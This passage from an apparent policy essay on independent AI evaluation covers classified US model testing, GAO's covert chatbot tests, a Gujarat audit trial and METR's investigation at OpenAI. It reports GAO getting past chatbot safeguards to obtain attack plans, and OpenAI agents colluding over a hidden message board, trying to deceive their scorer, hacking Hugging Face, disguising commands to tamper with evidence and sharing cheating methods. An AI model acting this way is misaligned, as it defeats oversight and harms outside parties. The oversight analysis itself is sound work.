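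Such a policy would not necessarily exclude Britain. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, before its public release. This is consistent with the official's account if American officials had already finished with Astra. The case of Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain this way. British officials told the Financial Times that it pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, but Anthropic may equally have been following a government request or limiting access for security reasons. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in mid-October that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

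Even if AISI's access to a new model is only delayed until after launch, British ministers have to rely on the developer or on Washington for the first days, when they may most need to act. Countries that relied on AISI's published results, such as Germany, lose that information too. In April, AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within about a week, and British ministers cited them in their letter to businesses.

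The United States has a reasonable argument for testing unreleased models before other countries do. A model may reveal weaknesses in American government systems, and each additional tester increases the risk that someone will steal it. This argument supports making other countries wait briefly better than it supports refusing them access. It is also weaker when applied to Britain than to most countries, because the American and British governments already share far more sensitive intelligence.

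### A legislature's own test

After Senator Maggie Hassan asked how people could misuse commercial AI tools, GAO, Congress's auditor, covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. It needed no one's permission because all four were already on the market. FedScoop reports that each chatbot refused some requests, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO's tester got past the safeguards every time. The resulting attack plans named specific targets, including a hotel and electrical substations, and three of the four suggested when to attack.

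GAO tested each product only once, which is too few tests to rank the products but still gives some evidence about the group. If such products withstood a determined user half the time, and the tests were independent, the chance of all four failing would be only 1 in 16. The four failures are therefore unlikely to be bad luck with products that are usually safe.

One company's representatives counted more than 300 of GAO's prompts and said that a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals, and the rest redirections towards something less dangerous. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the testers had got what they wanted anyway. His argument is stronger, because a terrorist needs only enough useful answers to complete a plan. Some of the answers the company counted as harmless may also have been useful in combination.

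Anthropic raised the stronger objection that GAO had not measured what a person could have achieved without a chatbot, so it could not say how much the chatbot added. If someone can write a plan in 12 hours with a chatbot, the chatbot adds little if he could write an equally good one in 14 hours with a search engine, but a great deal if he would otherwise need three months or give up.

GAO restricted its report much less than the White House restricted its reviews. GAO named the four products, described the scenarios and printed the companies' replies. Its decision to hide which product gave which answers was defensible, because otherwise readers would have compared products that had faced different tasks, and a would-be attacker might have picked the most helpful one. But the decision also spared the company with the worst-performing product embarrassment that might have pushed it to improve.

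Congress can act on this evidence. Hassan, whom FedScoop expects to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI safety and may seek stricter testing requirements. But GAO can covertly test only products anyone can buy, so it cannot tell Congress what an unreleased model can do or whether the NSA's benchmark works.

### Whether the secrecy is justified

If a benchmark were public, foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks the NSA knows how to detect and would concentrate on the others. Realistic tests may also need unrepaired flaws or techniques copied from real adversaries. An evaluator required to publish everything would have to leave these out, so secrecy could make the test better. A developer that knew the threshold for the label could also train its model to score just below it, avoiding the label without making the model safer.

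There is also a case for hiding some results and names. If the government announced that one model was far better than the rest at breaking into power stations, criminals would know which one to steal. They could use a list of trusted partners to work out which companies had the strongest defensive tools and which did not. Companies may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep quiet about it.

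These are good reasons to protect the tests, but they do not justify hiding how the government chooses partners, what legal authority it claims, or what a company agrees to when it takes part. Foreign spies gain little from knowing these things. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details should stay secret and argues for restricting only those.

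Secrecy about the rules also makes favouritism hard to detect. The administration had quarrelled publicly with Anthropic and was on better terms with OpenAI. If it restricts one company's model and approves another's, outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because of differences between the models or the companies' political standing. Even an honest official cannot prove that she treated both companies alike. Hickok contrasts the procedure with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts or independent experts can eventually review.

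Finally, a hidden review gives the public very little reassurance. People want an outside evaluator so they do not have to take the developer's word that a model is safe. If they cannot learn whether the review took place or what it required, they still have to take someone's word for it.

The government could answer most of these objections by publishing the framework and keeping the benchmark classified, which is roughly what the order suggests. The strongest remaining argument for secrecy is that the seven-page framework itself reveals something dangerous. Outsiders cannot rule that out, but the government's blanket refusal gives them little reason to believe it.

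### Whether the tests changed anything

Nobody outside the process can say whether a classified result has changed the release of any model. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June, before officials had finished the framework, but no public evidence links the request to a classified test. Sam Altman called the review of Astra "productive," which could mean that the NSA found a serious problem and OpenAI fixed it, or that the meetings went smoothly and nothing changed. The 28 withheld messages show that officials helped decide who got models early, but those decisions may have depended more on the customers than on any test score.

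Outsiders also do not know how many models have reached the threshold, whether any company has refused to take part, or whether the benchmark has missed a dangerous model. Astra is an unusual chance to check the benchmark, because AISI tested the same model before its release. If the two governments reached similar conclusions by different methods, that would be good evidence that both tests work. Only officials with access to the American results could make this comparison, and none has publicly said they have done so.

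Even the full files might not show whether the reviews matter. A company that expects a review may strengthen its safeguards beforehand, so the review could improve a model and still find nothing wrong. Another company may have already planned a gradual release and let the government take credit for it. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the release plan each company had before it heard about the review and the plan it finally followed.

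## Trials and proposals for making evaluators easier to trust

The best evidence on how to make evaluators more honest comes from pollution audits in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial they ran with the pollution regulator in the industrial state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat trial

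Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits the plant in three different seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business than an honest one. This was true even though audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

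The prices suggest that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched these checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

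The colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 59 per cent of these plants were emitting more soot and dust than the law allowed, whereas the auditors had reported 7 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance.

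The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, which made a report of compliance much more informative. Assuming auditors erred only in the plants' favour, the chance of a violation given a "compliant" reading was 34 per cent under the old system, compared with 44 per cent before the reading was known. Under the new system, it was about 8 per cent, compared with about 38 per cent before the reading was known.

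About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

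Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution when the plant did not choose and pay them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support each other. Higher pay alone, for example, would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and repeat checks would do less good if auditors still needed a lenient reputation to win clients. The package did not end false reporting. Auditors under the new system still put 39 per cent of their soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

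### What carries over to AI

Several American states are writing rules for AI auditors. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) survey these laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly audit by outside auditors who are competent and financially independent of them. California passed SB 813 in September 2026, but the law does not require developers to use the evaluators the state approves. A bill in Congress would require assessments every six months.

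Gujarat had compulsory audits, certified auditors and penalties for lying, but its regulator still considered the audit reports useless for enforcement. A law that requires audits but lets developers choose and pay the auditor could easily have the same result. Illinois requires financial independence, which is a safeguard, but its effect will depend largely on whether an auditor hoping for next year's contract counts as independent.

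Central payment looks like the easiest part to copy. Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund, so that the company under review no longer pays its evaluator directly. Random assignment is harder, because it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the trial's first year. Kalkar and colleagues say the supply of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors.

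Repeat checks of the kind used on chimneys carry over only partly to AI models. An engineering college could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. There is no agreed limit for a model's ability to hack or deceive. A second team could rerun a test on an AI model more exactly than anyone can repeat a chimney reading, but only if the developer keeps the same version available and gives the team access.

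The plants also cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them. Under America's voluntary framework for testing AI models, a more truthful evaluation might reach officials who have no settled procedure for acting on it. Similar reforms could therefore make evaluators more honest without changing how companies behave.

### How AI evaluators get access

Outside evaluators usually examine an unreleased model because its developer has invited or hired them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the developer sets the terms either way. Developers have reportedly withheld details about their models and allowed evaluators very little time. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements gave NIST, a government agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

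Even a good evaluator may have to rely on the developer's account of its own product. METR, a non-profit research group that tests advanced AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Asking these questions is better than not asking them, since a false written answer could later embarrass OpenAI, but METR's confidence still depended partly on the company whose model it was judging.

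In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and embed outside evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges, including access to models before release. Anthropic then formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Embedded evaluators should be able to ask follow-up questions and notice problems outside an agreed list. But the company still decides whom to admit, and Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun.

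Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators and company staff share friends, professional circles and ideas about which AI risks matter. Embedding evaluators in company offices could strengthen these ties and shared views. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which might gain from a larger role for outsiders, but their affiliation does not affect whether the worry is valid.

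*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for independence. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and have the means to continue. An evaluator could meet one condition and fail another, for example if it can publish freely but loses access to the next model.

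Adan and colleagues applied this standard to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by a network of government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Britain and Singapore led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computers, money or models had at most partial independence.

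That finding is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and sustain tests as part of independence. It is still useful to an official reading a joint report. If several institutes signed the report but only one ran the models, the others have not corroborated its measurements.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must attack software and retrieve a hidden string. A mistake had made some tasks impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and looked for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

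OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their behavior seemed aimed more at understanding how the scorer worked than at stealing the answers.

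The investigators had far more evidence than the readers of most restricted evaluations have. They spent six days at OpenAI and obtained over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps.

OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all of the transcripts date from those days.) They were not to examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI also wrote its own report, which METR did not see before publication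 and did not check.

Readers must therefore trust OpenAI on whether the data are complete. METR says a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from its datasets. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR assessed, an agent had also tampered with the evidence by disguising at least one command it ran. All the examples METR found were minor, but readers cannot rule out that METR missed better disguises.

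Readers also depend on METR's methods, which were weaker than usual because of the volume of material. Three people could not read a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong, an online forum, relayed METR's statement that it had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an AI agent reviewing a transcript failed to say plainly that the behaviour in it was malicious. The investigators also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

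Finally, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations. METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says so. That statement is a good safeguard because METR would risk its reputation by signing a false one, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement of what was important.

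METR took no fee, though its analysis used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR admits that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it kept in mind that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions. A Gujarat auditor risked losing a plant's fees if it reported a violation. Paying evaluators from a central fund would remove that pressure, but METR would still risk losing access, so AI evaluators also need a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw.

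One LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, and wanted investigators to have the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let METR return for more data. Both points are fair, and the report is better evidence than OpenAI's word alone. Its damaging findings deserve more trust than its reassuring ones because OpenAI could have objected to them and had more reason to. But OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a conference three weeks earlier, so it may have given up little by letting METR describe it.

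In early September, news broke of a separate incident from May. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language programming site and used it to share ways of cheating on tasks. OpenAI had known for weeks and had not told the public. Two outsiders found the edits by searching the open web, without access to the company. Because METR's report covered a narrow range of dates, it could have been correct in every detail and still left readers thinking that the July incident was more unusual than it was.

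### Checking part of a restricted evaluation

An official who will never see a whole evaluation may still be able to have part of it checked.

The NSA both helps write the classified benchmark and decides which models meet it, so one proposal is to add a second assessor with security clearance. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

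A second assessor could catch a bad benchmark as well as a badly run test. But the Defense Department sponsors these centres and also includes the NSA, whose work they would be checking. The centres would be independent of the developers but much less so of the NSA. The public would also have to trust two secret evaluators instead of one, although that is an improvement if the two are likely to make different mistakes.

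To address the fear of leaks, Kalkar and colleagues suggest secure facilities called "data vaults", an idea from European law, where evaluators can examine confidential material but face limits on copying or keeping it. METR's visits to OpenAI were similar. Such a facility protects the developer's secrets, but it can't show that the developer put all the relevant evidence inside. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let evaluators choose what they need to see and have an arbitrator settle disputes. If evidence were still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the developer would gain nothing by withholding it.

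Under other proposals, readers would know how closely evaluators had examined a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. METR's investigation does not fit neatly on this scale because METR had unusually deep access to one incident and almost none to the rest of the company.

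A level would help an official judge how much weight to give an audit. She might also misread it, as the army captains in Samet's study misread "cannot be judged" as a bad sign. A high level means that the auditors investigated thoroughly, so a model could fail a level 4 audit, or could pass a level 1 audit and still be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, and they want its conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

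Cryptography might one day replace some of this trust. Anthropic's published hashes can show only that it has not altered its hidden findings. In a fuller method, the developer would hash the model itself, run a stated test, and produce a mathematical proof that the model with that hash got the reported score. Anyone could verify the proof without seeing the model or the test questions. An inspector could also check that the evaluator had tested the right version by comparing the hash with that of the model on sale.

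Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the test, so the method suits short tests with fixed questions better than tests like AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, where the proof would also have to cover the network. A secure chip that signs a record of what it ran needs less computing power, but readers then have to trust the chip and its maker. Under either method, a developer could run a test twenty times and publish only the best result, unless it had to register each attempt beforehand.

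Evaluators could also build a track record with sealed forecasts. An evaluator might forecast an 80 per cent chance that somebody will find a universal jailbreak within six months, and publish a hash of the forecast. It would need to add a long random string before hashing, or anyone could discover the forecast by trying every percentage from 0 to 100. After six months, the evaluator reveals the forecast and the string, and the public can score the forecast. A common score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If somebody did find a jailbreak, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and one of 50 per cent scores 0.25.

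These scores would give officials a better estimate of r, the chance that a source is reliable, but only after many predictions. If one evaluator's "80 per cent" predictions come true 80 per cent of the time and another's only 60 per cent, they would get about 16 and 12 right out of 20, and luck could hide much of that difference. A forecast of harm is also hard to score if officials act on the warning and prevent the harm. Evaluators could avoid this problem by predicting what another laboratory will find when it tests the same model, since precautions would not change that result.

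| Check | How far it has got | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random repeat checks | Part of a randomised trial with pollution auditors | A second team needs access |
| Work on the developer's premises | METR's visits to OpenAI | Staff time and limits on what evaluators can take away |
| Cleared second assessor | Proposed for American AI testing | Time added to each review |
| Assurance levels | Level 1 matches the best current practice; levels 3 and 4 need more research | Deeper access and more auditors |
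| Proof that a test ran | Anthropic has used hashes; the full proof is a proposal | Computing power |
| Sealed forecasts | A proposal for AI evaluators | Years of forecasts before the record means much |

### A genuine result from the wrong test

Most of these checks can help show that an evaluator ran a test and reported the result honestly, but the test may still be a poor guide to the danger. For example, even perfect proof that AISI had run its April tests of Mythos Preview would not have shown how the model would fare against a well-defended network, because the test networks had no defenders.

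Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. The developer reports that it passed a test that catches half of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. She thinks there is an even chance that the developer would have reported a pass whatever the result, so her estimate falls only to about 8 per cent. With proof that the result was genuine, it would fall to about 5 per cent. A test that catches 95 per cent of dangerous models would also bring it to between 5 and 6 per cent without proof. With both the proof and the better test, it would fall to 0.6 per cent.

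An evaluator who invests only in proof or only in better tests will soon stop reassuring a decision-maker. Gujarat's auditors faced less of this problem because the law had already set which pollutants to measure and the limits for each. For AI, people still have to argue about what to test. Kalkar and colleagues propose that, before testing begins, evaluators record their question, their methods and the evidence they need, and that they explain any later changes. A reviewer with clearance could then criticise the choice of test before the result gives anyone a reason to defend it.

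### Security, delay and capture

Developers and governments can object that each additional assessor could leak a model's secrets or help someone steal it. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems. The comparison has limits, since stolen financial records do not give a thief a powerful hacking tool. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel. American law gives each weapons laboratory's experts access to the others' weapons data so that they can challenge one another. Kalkar and colleagues would restrict the full findings to the company and an oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the company has to fix something. They would publish a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. Officials could learn a good deal from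 this statement, and it would not explain how to break into a system.

Delay is a stronger objection when the danger is urgent. Liu concedes that a second assessor would add time and expense, but replies that the research centres already have the contracts, buildings and staff. A second assessment could therefore start sooner, but the tests would take just as long. Gujarat's repeat checks suggest a way to avoid this delay. They came after the auditor's visit and covered only a fifth of the readings, so they need not have held up any reports. The trial cannot isolate their effect, but knowing that a check might come probably made auditors more careful. Similarly, an official could act on a first evaluation by Friday while a second team checked it over the following weeks. If the first evaluator had been careless, the official would find out before that evaluator's next report and might still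 be able to reverse the decision.

The hardest objection is that whoever controls an evaluator's money, access or career may come to control its findings. Central funds, random assignment and an arbitrator would weaken the developer's control. Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that audits the auditors. But the new bodies would need staff too, and if nearly everyone who understands advanced AI has the same background, they could share the same blind spots. The Gujarat trial is encouraging about financial incentives, because the same firms became more honest when their incentives changed. It provides little evidence about shared beliefs, since auditors and colleges already agreed on what pollution was.

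Governments could test some of this. There are too few leading AI developers to assign half of them to a new system, as the researchers did with 473 plants, but each developer undergoes many separate tests. A regulator could choose at random which tests a second team will repeat, and tell only some evaluators that a check is possible. Comparing the two groups' errors would show whether the threat of a check makes AI evaluators more accurate. The regulator would have to want to know the result, as the one in Gujarat seems to have done. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, it had approved the changes under study and joined the study team from the start.
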